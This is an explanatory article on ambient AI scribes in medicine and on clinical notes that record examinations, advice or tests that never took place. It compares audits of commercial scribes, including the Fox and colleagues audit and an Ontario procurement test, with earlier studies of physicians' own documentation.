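# Ambient AI scribes and notes that record care which did not occur

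## How ambient scribes draft notes and how quality measures read them

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a medical consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinical note from the recording. The clinician checks and signs the draft, and other clinicians, insurers and quality assessors then rely on it as the account of the visit. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report an audit in which they ran recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. During one telephone consultation, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not. The scribe's draft still included a physical-examination section, which described the patient's rash as if the clinician had looked at it.

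A false statement of care is a sentence in a note saying that the clinician examined, asked, advised, assessed or did something else during the visit when the clinician did not. Such a sentence looks normal to someone reading the note. If the note records a rash as an examination finding when the clinician did not examine the patient, a doctor who reads it a month later will assume a colleague saw the rash, and an assessor counting examined patients will count one too many.

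The software has spread quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimate from a 2025 survey that 73% of US hospitals use AI for ambient documentation (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Use by individual doctors is lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of respondents used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, a wider category than scribes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 14% of the 1,003 British general practitioners surveyed in August 2025 used a scribe.

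### From the microphone to the signature

Doctors have dictated notes to speech-recognition software for years, choosing each sentence themselves. The editorial *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, 2025) recounts how large language models enabled software to compose a note from a conversation. An ambient scribe selects and words the sentences in the draft, and the doctor then decides which to keep.

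Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe four steps: a microphone records the consultation, speech recognition transcribes it, a language model drafts a structured note, and the clinician reviews and signs the note. Each step can introduce its own kind of error.

In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians in the English clinics they observed greeted the patient, asked for consent, started the recording on a phone or desktop computer and usually stopped it once the patient had left. The recording therefore omits anything said before consent. The software then isolates the speech and works out who is speaking, a step called diarization. A mistake here can attribute the patient's words to the doctor.

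Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript. The typical error at this stage is a misheard word, and drug names are a hazard because many sound alike.

The language model works from the transcript, dropping small talk and keeping what is relevant to the visit. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* gives the example of a relative's recent cancer diagnosis. The model also groups related remarks scattered over twenty minutes and puts lay words into clinical language. It writes new sentences to do this, so the draft can contain a claim that nobody in the room made.

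A template of headings, instructions and stock wording fixes the form of the note and affects what the model writes. The model receives part of the template as a prompt, meaning written instructions. A supplier told Cresswell and colleagues that clinicians kept wanting to adjust their own prompts, but that the health-care organisation refused because it had not approved the changes. If a template has a heading for the physical examination, that heading appears in every note, even for telephone visits. The model may leave the section empty, state that no examination took place, or fill it in.

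An integrated scribe then places the draft directly in the record system, while users of a stand-alone product copy it across by hand. Text can also go from the record into the scribe, as when the researchers watched a hospital clinician paste in a patient's history, medications and test results. A sentence in the draft may therefore be supported by the chart even if nothing in the conversation supports it.

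In the last step, sign-off, the clinician reviews and signs the draft, which makes it the legal record. Fox and colleagues note that in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device. That ruling depends on the review taking place. In the United States, medical coders then read the signed note and assign the codes for the insurance claim. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, reports in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits what a provider can check independently. Without either, the note may be the only detailed account of the visit.

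### What a microphone can hear

Clinical notes follow a conventional order, and their sections differ in how much of the content is spoken aloud. The history is the patient's own account of the problem. The review of systems lists, by organ system, the symptoms the clinician asked about and the patient's answers. Both come from conversation, so a good recording should contain nearly all of their content.

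The physical examination consists of looking, pressing and listening, and a clinician working without a scribe has no reason to announce the results. The assessment is a judgement that the clinician may or may not explain to the patient. The clinician tells the patient some of the plan and enters the rest into the computer as orders and prescriptions. Users in the study by Cresswell and colleagues found that the scribe was poor at capturing the reasoning behind their questions, and they had to add details that a note requires but nobody says aloud, such as reimbursement codes.

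Some clinicians have changed how they talk to close the gap. Dina Capalongo, a primary care doctor in Pennsylvania, told KFF Health News that she now has to say aloud what she is doing and finding during an examination. When she listens to the artery under a patient's jaw, she might say that she hears no "bruit", a murmur that can point to narrowed vessels. An English general practitioner described speaking "as if there was a ghost in the room" and felt the habit made the consultation more robotic. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a colorectal surgeon in Minnesota, holds back her findings during uncomfortable examinations, because a running commentary can frighten the patient, and records them after the visit.

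Her practice is clinically sensible, and it produces a note whose examination section matches nothing on the recording.

### The forms a false statement of care takes

The table below shows five recurring forms. The examples of advice and of a plan come from the audit by Fox and colleagues, and the other three are invented.

| Form | What the note records | What happened in the visit |
|---|---|---|
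| Default-normal examination | Heart sounds normal, chest clear | Nobody listened to the chest; the template supplied the wording |
| Unasked negative | Patient denies chest pain | Nobody raised chest pain |
| Advice not given | The clinician advised on the risks of aspirin | The clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed them |
| Assessment recorded as completed | Depression screening completed, negative | The clinician remarked that the patient seemed cheerful |
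| Plan recorded as done | ECG (heart tracing) performed in clinic today | The patient still had to arrange the ECG with reception |

The first form comes from default-normal text, which is ready-made wording that records an examination or symptom review as normal unless someone changes it. The error in the telephone case appeared in the same section of the note but had a different cause. The scribe recorded the history as an examination, so although the description of the rash may have been quite accurate, the note falsely claimed that a clinician had observed it.

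A note can also record a plan as carried out after the clinician has dropped it. In one consultation in the audit, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the proposal and chose a wrist brace instead. The note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

Other errors in scribe notes are just as serious but are not false statements of care. An omission is missing content, as when a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis and the note included the resulting advice but no diagnosis. A commission error is wrong or invented content, a category that includes every false statement of care but also other mistakes. In one note, Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, quite possibly through a misheard word. The drug was wrong, but the clinician had prescribed something. An invented plan is also a different kind of error. KFF Health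 News gives the example of a draft in which the doctor plans a referral to a neurologist that the doctor may never have mentioned. This could send a patient to the wrong clinic, but it does not record care as already delivered.

Published error schemes do not give records of care that did not occur a category of their own. Fox and colleagues sort their findings under four headings from the earlier literature: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. The examination by telephone and the advice on aspirin both fall under addition, the ECG falls under wrong output, and the thumb splint fits none of the four. No single heading therefore shows how often notes record care that did not occur, so a reader has to look at the individual kinds of error.

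### The silent examination

Suppose a patient sees a clinician about a cough, and the scribe's draft note includes the line "Lungs clear" although nobody mentioned the lungs. The clinician may have listened to the patient's lungs, heard normal breathing and not said so, in which case the line is true, but the recording gave the model no basis for it. Or the clinician may have heard crackles, so the examination took place but the finding in the note is wrong. Or the clinician may not have examined the lungs at all. The recording could sound much the same in all three cases.

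The line about the lungs is an unsupported statement, meaning that nothing in the recording supports it. Whether it is also false depends on what happened in the room, and for an examination the audio often cannot settle that. An observer, a video, or the clinician's own memory could, if someone asks the clinician soon enough. The telephone case is useful because the clinician could not have examined the lungs by telephone. Fox and colleagues found examination findings of this type in ten consultations whose transcripts show that no examination took place. For in-person visits, comparing notes with recordings gives something closer to an upper limit on the number of false examination sentences, because the unsupported sentences include the false ones and an unknown number of true ones.

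Questions and advice are easier to check because a clinician normally has to speak to ask or advise. If a complete recording contains no question about chest pain, "denies chest pain" is very probably an unasked negative. But the patient may have filled in a symptom form in the waiting room, or the exchange may have happened before the clinician pressed record.

An error rate can change several-fold depending on how reviewers treat content that nobody spoke. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Vachhani and colleagues (2026), a vendor's research team, in which the rate of flagged content in one set of notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable clinical inferences were counted as supported. This standard may be fair for judging whether a summary makes clinical sense, but it is poor for establishing that an examination happened, because a reviewer could reasonably infer a normal chest for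 most patients, whether or not anyone examined them.

### How a quality measure reads the note

Health services and insurers use records to judge, and sometimes to pay for, the quality of care. In British general practice, the Quality and Outcomes Framework rewards surgeries for high-quality care. Primary care staff told Cresswell and colleagues that they wanted their documentation to contain the terms and details that coding for the framework requires, and the researchers expect this feature to matter for wider adoption of scribes. The request is reasonable, but it also gives vendors and practices a reason to favour drafts that contain the required terms.

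A documentation-based quality measure is a score that assessors compute from patient records. The denominator is the number of patients who should have received a particular kind of care, and the numerator is the number of those patients whose records contain evidence of it. Depending on the measure, that evidence may be a code, a ticked field or a sentence that a reviewer or program finds in the text. Suppose a practice has 200 diabetic patients and a measure requires a yearly foot examination. If 150 records show one, the practice scores 75%. If a scribe then adds "feet examined, sensation intact" to the notes of ten other patients whose feet were not examined, and the measure accepts that sentence, the score rises to 80%. Omitting an examination that did happen tends to get noticed, because the missing entry lowers the score and may prompt a reminder or a query from staff who remember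 doing the work. A false entry raises the score and stops the reminder. The practice has a better score and the insurer sees that the requirement is met, so only the patient has a reason to object, and they would have to read the note and recognise that a short clinical phrase refers to something that never happened.

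## What physicians recorded but did not do before AI scribes

Long before language models drafted notes, physicians were signing notes that recorded care they had not given. To count such entries, researchers need an account of the visit from a source other than the physician, which they have obtained by sending actors as patients, hiding audio recorders or placing observers in the room.

### Actor patients and hidden recorders

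An unannounced standardised patient is an actor who plays a scripted case at an ordinary appointment. The physician has agreed to take part in the research but does not know which patient is the actor. Because every physician gets the same case, the researchers can list beforehand the questions, examinations and treatments it calls for. They then check whether each item appears in the actor's report and in the physician's note.

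Dresselhaus, Luck and Peabody (2002), in *The ethical problem of false positives*, used this method in the general medicine clinics of two US Veterans Affairs medical centres. They randomly selected 20 physicians, some still in specialist training, and each saw eight actors, for a total of 160 visits. False positives, which were items that appeared in the record but not in the actor's report, made up 6.4% of all items measured.

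The false-positive rates by type of care were 33.0% for physical examination, 30.4% for diagnosis, 16.6% for history and 8.2% for treatment. All four exceed the overall 6.4%, so they must have a different denominator. A false-positive rate is normally the share of undone care that the record shows as done, and that definition fits the figures. *How well does chart abstraction measure quality?* (Luck, Peabody and colleagues, 2000) describes what appear to be the same 160 visits. The actors reported that 32% of the necessary care was not done, and the records showed about 19% of that undone care as done, or roughly 6% of all items. On this reading, when a physician skipped an examination the case called for, the record still contained it about one time in three.

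Even so, the records made the care look worse than it was. They contained 54% of the necessary items, compared with the 68% that the actors reported, because physicians left out far more than they added. Individual physicians' false-positive rates ranged from 9.8% to 39.7%. Dresselhaus and colleagues doubted that most physicians regularly falsified records on purpose, but could not exclude fraud in some instances.

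If an actor playing a patient forgets that the physician asked a question, a truthful entry in the note is counted as false. Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, had their actors carry concealed audio recorders to visits with 36 Veterans Affairs physicians and compared 105 notes with the recordings. They counted 636 errors, made up of 181 findings in the notes that had not taken place in the visit and 455 findings that the physicians had left out. That is an average of 1.7 false entries and 4.3 omissions per note, though some of the 181 may be true records of examinations done silently, which an audio recording would miss. Ninety percent of the notes contained at least one error, but that figure includes notes whose only errors were omissions.

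Discrepancies also occur with real patients. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compares the notes from 49 recorded Veterans Affairs visits with the transcripts. It found that 31 notes accurately reflected what was said about issues the patient raised, but only 21 did so for issues the clinician raised. These counts are weak evidence of how often notes falsely record care, because a note can misreport a conversation in many other ways.

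### Symptom reviews and examinations in the emergency department

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, observed resident physicians in two teaching-hospital emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. They described the project as a time-and-motion study so that the physicians would not write more careful notes than usual. Two recorders in the examination room captured the conversation. At least one observer, usually an undergraduate whom the team had trained and tested, was also in the room and ticked off each examination manoeuvre on a checklist, so the team could check examinations as well as talk.

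Twelve physicians took part, with 20 encounters each. When the researchers revealed their real purpose, three physicians withdrew over privacy concerns, leaving nine physicians and 180 encounters in the analysis. If the three expected their notes to compare badly, the published figures are too favourable, but nobody can check this.

Physicians documented a median of 14 body systems in the review of systems, but recordings of the encounters supported a median of 5. The recordings confirmed 755 of the 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5%. Much of the gap comes from a stock sentence in 97 of the 177 notes, which stated that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent. The researchers took this to mean that the physician had covered all 14. When they ignored the sentence and counted only the systems that physicians had listed individually, the recordings confirmed 54.2%. Reading the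 sentence literally seems to me a fair way to test what was written, though a physician may well have meant something looser. The median observed encounter lasted 6.6 minutes, which leaves little time to ask about 14 body systems and also examine the patient.

For the physical examination, the researchers counted only wording that implied a visible act. "Lungs clear to auscultation" counted because it requires a stethoscope, while "respirations unlabored" did not. Observers confirmed the examination of 760 of the 1,429 body systems documented with such wording (53.2%).

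Some of the examinations that observers could not confirm may still have taken place. A senior physician also signed each note and could edit it, and may have examined the patient while the observer was elsewhere with the resident. Jetté and Kwon (2019) add in an invited commentary, *Electronic Health Records*, that students without medical training might not have recognised an unusual version of a manoeuvre, such as a variant test for the Babinski sign, a reflex of the foot. However, pairs of students who independently watched the same 53 patients agreed 96.8% of the time. The scoring also favoured the physicians. When a symptom could belong to several body systems, the researchers assigned it so as to raise the number discussed and lower the number documented.

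The best evidence against observer error is how the unconfirmed entries were distributed across body regions. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, the observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of those regions, but 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The observers could recognise an ear, nose and throat examination, because they confirmed all eight recorded for patients with complaints in that region. Evidently, the physicians examined the part of the body that the patient complained about, and many of the other entries were not based on an examination.

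### Default-normal text and the billing rules

Template text that lists normal findings by default would produce this distribution, because a physician who examines a painful abdomen edits that line and leaves the ready-made wording for the ears and throat as it was. In hospital note templates from UT Southwestern, a medical school in Texas, the review of systems already contains "No fatigue, fever, chills, night sweats, change in weight, change in appetite". The templates also offer a choice of sentences about vaccination. One says that the patient declined a flu vaccine despite a discussion of the health risks, so a physician who picks it in a hurry documents advice as well as a refusal.

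Automatic text is attractive because it is fast. One action fills in a whole section, but to make the section accurate, the physician must read every line and delete what does not apply. A note can therefore contain false findings that nobody decided to write. Yadav, Kazanji and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of accuracy of physical examination findings in initial progress notes*, compared notes from before and after a move from paper to electronic records and found more inaccurate examination findings in the electronic notes. Berdahl and colleagues also suspected automatic text, but could not separate the effects of templates, checkboxes, copied passages and other shortcuts.

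In the United States, payment gave physicians a second reason to write longer notes. In 1995 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, tied payment for visits to what the physician documented, chiefly the history, examination and medical decision-making. Weiner and colleagues explain that to bill a new patient's visit at level 4, the second-highest level, a physician needed a set number of history, symptom-review and examination elements in the note. A longer list of normal findings could therefore support a higher bill. In 2009 Congress created incentive payments for adopting electronic records. Jetté and Kwon report that their use among general acute hospitals rose from 9% in 2008 to 44% in 2012. Physicians thus acquired software that could generate the required text while payment still depended on it.

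Weiner and colleagues compared the billing level that the note justified with the level that the recording justified for each of their 105 visits. Although omissions were more than twice as common as false entries in these notes, the note supported a higher level than the recording in 21 visits and a lower one in only 4. Forty visits qualified for level 4 based on the notes, compared with 23 based on the recordings, so the notes inflated the number by 74%.

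Billing is probably not the whole explanation. Berdahl and colleagues chose two hospitals partly to see whether local billing pressure changed how physicians documented, and the same physicians behaved similarly at both. Medical students do not bill, but *Patterns of Misrepresentation of Clinical Findings on Patient Notes* deals with the same type of error in a licensing examination, where candidates see actor patients and write up the findings. They are graded, however, and a fuller note may look like a better one.

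CMS conceded in 2017 that its guidelines might be burdensome and outdated, especially for the history and the examination. It issued new payment rules in November 2018, which took effect for office visits in January 2021. UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds* describes the requirement for some of these visits as a "medically appropriate" history and examination. The new rules stopped rewarding physicians for listing extra body systems at an office visit, but they left in place the templates and any quality measure that accepts a sentence in the note as proof of care. The coding rules for emergency department visits did not change until 2023.

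It is unclear whether physicians' notes became more truthful as a result. Berdahl's observers finished in 2018, Schwartz's actors (below) finished in March 2019, and Weiner's paper appeared in April 2020, so all the visits they studied took place before the change.

### Feedback to physicians

If false entries come largely from habit, showing physicians the false entries in their own notes might reduce them. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, tried this with 59 primary care physicians and nurse practitioners in New Jersey, all in practices that an insurer paid partly on care metrics. Between 2017 and 2019, actors with hidden recorders made 217 visits, playing patients with diabetes or back pain. Their scripts gave the clinician openings to screen for depression, discuss smoking or recommend cancer screening. After two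 visits, each clinician received a report comparing what they had done with what they had documented, followed by a coaching call. Actors then made two more visits to test the effect.

The researchers classed a behaviour as "fictitious" if it was documented in the note but absent from the recording. They also read the intake paperwork and counted a depression screen as performed if it appeared there. Most of the other target behaviours, such as asking about a missed medicine or advising on smoking, can be checked from audio.

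Fictitious entries fell from 18% of the behaviours checked to 16%. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.90). This may look like a larger improvement than two percentage points partly because the ratio compares fictitious entries with correct ones, and clinicians gave more of the expected care after feedback (56%, up from 46%). Some of the improvement in the ratio may therefore come from clinicians doing and recording more, with little change in how often they recorded things they had skipped.

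Sound advice on quitting smoking rose from 24% to 58% of the occasions that called for it, but fictitious entries about smoking showed no clear change. Fictitious entries in the other five groups of items, taken separately, also showed no clear change. The odds ratio for the review of systems, for example, was 0.94. The study also had no control group for documentation, because the matched comparison practices supplied only insurance claims. Feedback probably improved the care, but the evidence that it made the notes more accurate is weak.

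### The human baseline

The four studies measure the same problem in different units, so comparing their figures with an AI scribe's error rate requires knowing what each study counted. The table gives the main results as shares or counts of care that the note recorded but the witness did not confirm.

| Study | Witness | Recorded but not confirmed | Counted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresselhaus and colleagues | Actor's report | 6.4% | All items checked |
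| Berdahl and colleagues, symptom review | Audio recording | 61.5% | Body systems recorded |
| Berdahl and colleagues, examination | Observer | 46.8% | Body systems recorded with verifiable wording |
| Weiner and colleagues | Audio recording | 181 findings | 105 notes |
| Schwartz and colleagues, before feedback | Audio recording | 18% | All behaviours checked |

Dresselhaus's result can be roughly compared with Berdahl's by estimating the share of recorded items that had not happened. If the records contained 54% of the necessary items, and false positives amounted to 6.4% of all items, that share was about 12%. This is still far below Berdahl's figures, which is unsurprising because Dresselhaus's checklist covered only care that the case called for, while Berdahl's observers checked everything in the examination, relevant or not. The denominators are easy to confuse. Schwartz and colleagues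 cite earlier work with actor patients, including Dresselhaus's, for the claim that nearly a third of recorded examination manoeuvres do not occur, but that figure more probably refers to manoeuvres that the physician skipped.

Some older comparisons found far fewer false entries by physicians. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes a study in which records had a specificity of 99% for smoking counselling, 100% for alcohol counselling and 93% for measuring blood pressure. Specificity is the share of visits without the service whose records correctly showed none, so these records almost never reported counselling that had not occurred. They captured only 31% of the smoking counselling that took place. In another study in the review, specificity ranged from 9% to 100% depending on the service. This may be because physicians have to write some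 entries deliberately while templates supply others, though the review's figures cannot confirm it.

Berdahl's data also include a small comparison with human scribes, who write the note while the physician sees the patient. Scribes helped with 88 of the 180 encounters. The recordings confirmed 36.7% of symptom-review entries in encounters with a scribe and 40.1% in those without. For examination entries, the figures were 53.6% and 52.8%. The comparison gives no sign that having another person write the note kept unsupported entries out, but the evidence is weak because every encounter with a scribe took place at one hospital and the study was too small to detect modest differences.

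These studies show that physicians sometimes recorded care that did not occur even without AI scribes, but the rate in current practice is hard to estimate from them. The samples range from 9 to 59 clinicians, all in the United States and nearly all in general medicine or emergency departments. Many were trainees, and the participants had agreed to take part, which physicians with something to hide may be less inclined to do. Weiner and colleagues warn against generalising their error rates beyond a small group of Veterans Affairs physicians. The software and billing rules have also changed since. A convincing comparison would have physicians document some visits with an ambient scribe and similar visits without one, then check both sets of notes against the same independent witness.

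In an interview about the Berdahl study, *How Often Does Doctor’s Note Match What Happens in Exam Room?*, one of its researchers suggested that an accurate transcript made from the audio could be much more valuable to patients than the current system. Ambient scribes produce a transcript, but the note they draft from it can also contain default-normal text.

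## Consultations replayed through commercial scribes

An AI scribe's note is easier to check than a physician's, because the software needs only the sound of a consultation. To check a physician's note, researchers had to get an actor, a recorder or an observer into the room. With scribes, they can play the same recording to several products and compare each draft with the transcript before a clinician corrects it. Such a test can show whether commercial products ever write false statements of care, but it cannot show what happens with real patients or how many errors clinicians remove.

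### How Fox and colleagues searched for errors

The August 2026 preprint by Fox and colleagues covers 142 consultations. Of these, 57 are recordings of British clinicians seeing actor patients in primary care, and 45 are simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves. In 30 of them they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle, and a team member who did not know about the planted details wrote the remaining ten.

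Three commercial products, called Scribes A, B and C in the preprint, then wrote notes on these consultations. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcript through a software interface and wrote one note per consultation from each of two templates. Scribe A produced 282 notes, B produced 141 and C produced 142, for a total of 565. Most of the notes date from August 2026 and the rest from June.

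Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. In eleven passes it looked for one known type of error, such as a plan written up as done, and in the twelfth for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both read the full note and transcript for each remaining candidate, with instructions to reject it if rejection was at all defensible. When they disagreed, a third model decided. This panel upheld 618 findings, about one in ten of the candidates kept. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one upheld finding.

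Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing the panel's verdicts. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and a clinician with no part in the study agreed with 12 of 12. The researchers had also mixed in 13 candidates that the panel had rated as important but rejected, and the clinicians accepted all 13. The panel probably raised few false alarms, though clinicians may tend to accept whatever someone flags for them. It also seems to have rejected real errors, and with a more lenient instruction it would have upheld far more candidates.

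The 31.3% figure covers errors of every kind, including invented patient names, missing allergies and wrong dates, so the share of notes that record care which did not occur must be smaller.

### Six groups of errors that claim care

Fox and colleagues grouped the findings by how similar their descriptions were, which produced 17 groups and left 55 findings ungrouped. Six of the groups consist of claims that a clinician did something during the visit.

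| What the note claims | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An examination, in a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | A physical-examination section describes a rash after a telephone call |
| A test already done | 32 | 11 | An ECG that the patient still had to arrange appears as performed |
| Advice given, or a symptom denied | 20 | 8 | A question about earlier advice on aspirin appears as advice given that day |
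| A prescription issued | 14 | 4 | A choice between two antibiotics appears as two prescriptions |
| A vital sign measured | 13 | 4 | The patient's own temperature reading from home appears as an observed measurement |
| A device applied | 11 | 1 | A thumb splint appears as applied after the clinician had withdrawn it |

Together they contain 132 of the 618 findings, or 21%.

The examination group is the most convincing because an examination done without speaking cannot explain findings from a remote consultation. All 42 findings come from Scribes B and C. In at least one consultation, two products independently made this type of error, so it is not limited to one vendor.

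The panel was less willing to uphold an examination error when the transcript left room for doubt. The search for history written up as examination produced 225 candidates, and the panel upheld 18. (Other searches found the rest of the group.) One rejected candidate involved skin findings in a consultation where the panel thought the clinician might have done more than take a history. In another, the clinician had explained the warning signs of meningitis, including a rash that does not fade under pressure, and the note read as though someone had seen such a rash on the patient. The independent clinician judged both to be genuine errors. The 42 findings therefore come mainly from consultations where the error was beyond dispute, and they provide little evidence about invented examinations during in-person visits.

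Tests and prescriptions wrongly recorded as done may also be undercounted. The search for plans or possibilities written as done or definite produced 552 candidates, of which the panel upheld 25, the lowest share for any type of error. Many of the other candidates may not have involved care at all, since the category also includes suspected diagnoses written as certain. But Fox and colleagues consider this count the most likely to be too low.

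The two measures of seriousness disagree for the advice group. Claude Opus 5 graded 15 of the 20 findings as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change treatment or safety. The same model also supplied the panel's importance rating, which was high for only 4 of them. This disagreement matters because the first filter discarded 7,780 candidates as unimportant before the panel saw them, and nobody audited the discarded candidates. Invented advice may seem clinically minor but still count towards a quality measure.

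In the vital-signs example, the scribe also recorded the patient's 37°C as 13.7°C. A clinician would probably notice the error. If the scribe had copied the number correctly, the home reading would have looked like one taken in the clinic.

The 11 findings in the splint group are much weaker evidence than 11 separate errors would be, because they amount to about two errors, by two products, in one conversation. They show that a scribe can miss a change of mind, but not how often this happens.

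Counting by group is also imprecise. The six groups exclude 16 findings in which the note denied swelling or redness. In the published example, the clinician had examined the patient's knees and found both, so the note gave the wrong result for an examination that did take place. The groups also exclude 21 findings about diabetes test results, such as a remembered value of about 7.7% that the note gave as a definite 7.0%. Some of these arguably present a patient's recollection as a laboratory result, and including all of them would raise the total to 153, or 25%.

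Scribe A wrote half the notes but accounts for only 17 of the 132 findings, compared with 42 for Scribe B and 73 for Scribe C. It had no findings in the examination, advice and vital-signs groups. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, with good reason, because Scribe A worked from a finished transcript while the others worked from audio. Up to 83 of Scribe A's 128 findings overall belong to groups made up mainly of omissions, including all 53 cases in which a note left out a diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. A product that writes down less may have fewer chances to record care that did not occur.

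### From findings to notes

The share of notes that record care which did not occur must be lower than 132 in 565 (nearly one in four), because several of the twelve searches often found the same error and the researchers counted it each time. They later had a model group the findings that a single correction would fix, which reduced the 618 findings to about 265 distinct errors and the 42 examination findings to about 13.

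Between 10 and 13 of the 565 notes, or about 2%, contained an examination that the panel agreed was invented. The 13 distinct errors lie in at most 13 notes, because the model grouped findings only within a single note, and in at least ten, because they came from ten consultations.

Fox and colleagues do not give the number of distinct errors for four of the other groups. The 79 findings in those groups would amount to about 34 errors at the average rate of 2.33 findings per error. Adding the 13 examination errors and the two splint errors gives about 49, in at most 49 notes, or 9% of the total. This ceiling is rough, and a second method, which compared the wording of the findings and merged fewer of them, would put it between 13% and 20%.

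An exact figure requires only a count of the different notes in each group. The researchers have already made such a count for other errors. When they excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an upheld error fell from 31.3% to 24.8%. They also released a record of every finding, with supporting quotations from the transcript. If those records identify the note each finding came from, anyone can do the same count for false statements of care. Outsiders cannot check the wording of the notes, because the researchers withheld them due to the products' terms of service.

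Even an exact count would not show how often a scribe invents an examination when the visit is by telephone, which is the most useful thing to know. The ten consultations are known only because a product failed on them, and the collection has no reliable label for the other remote visits. If it contains 20 remote consultations, scribes B and C wrote 40 notes on them, and 13 faulty notes would be about a third. If it contains 60, they wrote 120 notes, and 13 would be about a tenth. A simple, direct test would be to run consultations known to be by telephone through several products and count the notes with examination findings. This would be cheap, since the model calls for the whole audit cost about $530.

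### Actor patients, missing records and interested authors

None of the patients were real. Real consultations are longer and messier, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cover little beyond primary care and general outpatient visits in English. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of sources. The panel upheld at least one error in 43.4% of notes on the British recordings but in only 13.5% of notes on the ten consultations written without traps. The trap scenarios had more findings per note than those ten (0.475 against 0.297), but the difference could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. The false ECG came from a consultation that the researchers wrote, so it is stronger evidence that a product can make such an error than that such errors are common.

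No clinician wrote notes on the same consultations, so the audit cannot show whether scribes record more or less undelivered care than physicians do. The earlier observational studies do not answer this question either. Berdahl's observers failed to confirm 47% of the body systems that physicians recorded as examined, but that is a share of recorded examinations, while the 2% above is a share of notes, most of which may describe visits with a genuine examination. Comparing the two figures would make the scribes look far better than the evidence allows. Fox and colleagues mention one direct comparison, by Palm and colleagues (2025), in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of scribe notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters. A scribe vendor ran that study, and the reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about inventions of any kind.

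The products also had no access to patient records, which would have supplied most of the names and sexes they invented. The effect of records on false statements of care is harder to guess. A scribe with access to a test order may be less likely to describe the test as done, but it could also copy findings from an earlier examination into the new note.

The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems and so benefits when scribes appear to need evaluation. They disclose this and state that they used no Composo product in the measurement. They have also published their prompts, model versions and verdicts, so others can rerun the method. The conflict of interest matters more for the human checks, because one of the researchers did most of them. The audit covered only draft notes, so none of its figures describe signed notes.

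### The Ontario procurement test

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers many more products but only two consultations. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent the same two simulated recordings to every vendor bidding to join its list of approved scribes for health-care providers, and the bidders sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health assessed whether the notes were accurate and complete. Twenty vendors won approval. The auditor's staff later read the evaluators' comments and found that nine of the twenty products had invented information.

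Two of the four published examples are invented plans. Some notes included a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests, although nobody in the recordings had mentioned either. Like the neurology referral described earlier, these plans do not record care as having already happened, and neither does the third example, an invented statement that the patient had anxiety. The fourth, "no masses found", does, because it gives the result of an examination or a scan, and the recordings contained no discussion of one. The Auditor General of Ontario does not say how many of the nine products with reported inventions made a claim of this sort, so the most it could be is nine.

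Nine in twenty is a share of products. If each product wrote one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and at least nine (23%) contained an invention of some kind. The real figure could be higher, because vendors generated the notes on their own premises and could have run a recording several times or edited the result, though each signed a statement that it had not edited the notes. Approval is also weak evidence of accuracy, because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score and had no minimum. On the other hand, the list of approved vendors took effect in April 2025, so the test used products more than a year older than most of those in the Fox audit.

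### How other simulated audits classify the same error

Two simulated audits from 2025, both summarised by Fox and colleagues, give an upper limit on how many of the errors they found could be false statements of care. In the audit by Biro and colleagues, trainee doctors read scripted encounters to two commercial products, and reviewers sorted 127 errors. Additions made up 4% of the errors for one product and 11% for the other, or about ten errors in total. Wrong output accounted for about ten more. Reviewers would normally put a false statement of care in one of these two categories, so the audit probably contains no more than about 20 such statements. The exception would be a history recorded as an examination, which a reviewer might have classed as misplaced text, a category that made up a quarter of the second product's errors.

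Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated encounters to five commercial scribes. Omissions made up 76% of the errors. The other 24% covers everything the notes got wrong or partly wrong, with no separate share published for invented content. In both audits, omissions far outnumbered additions, much as they did in the physicians' notes that Weiner and colleagues checked. Neither audit's published figures separate invented examinations from invented symptoms.

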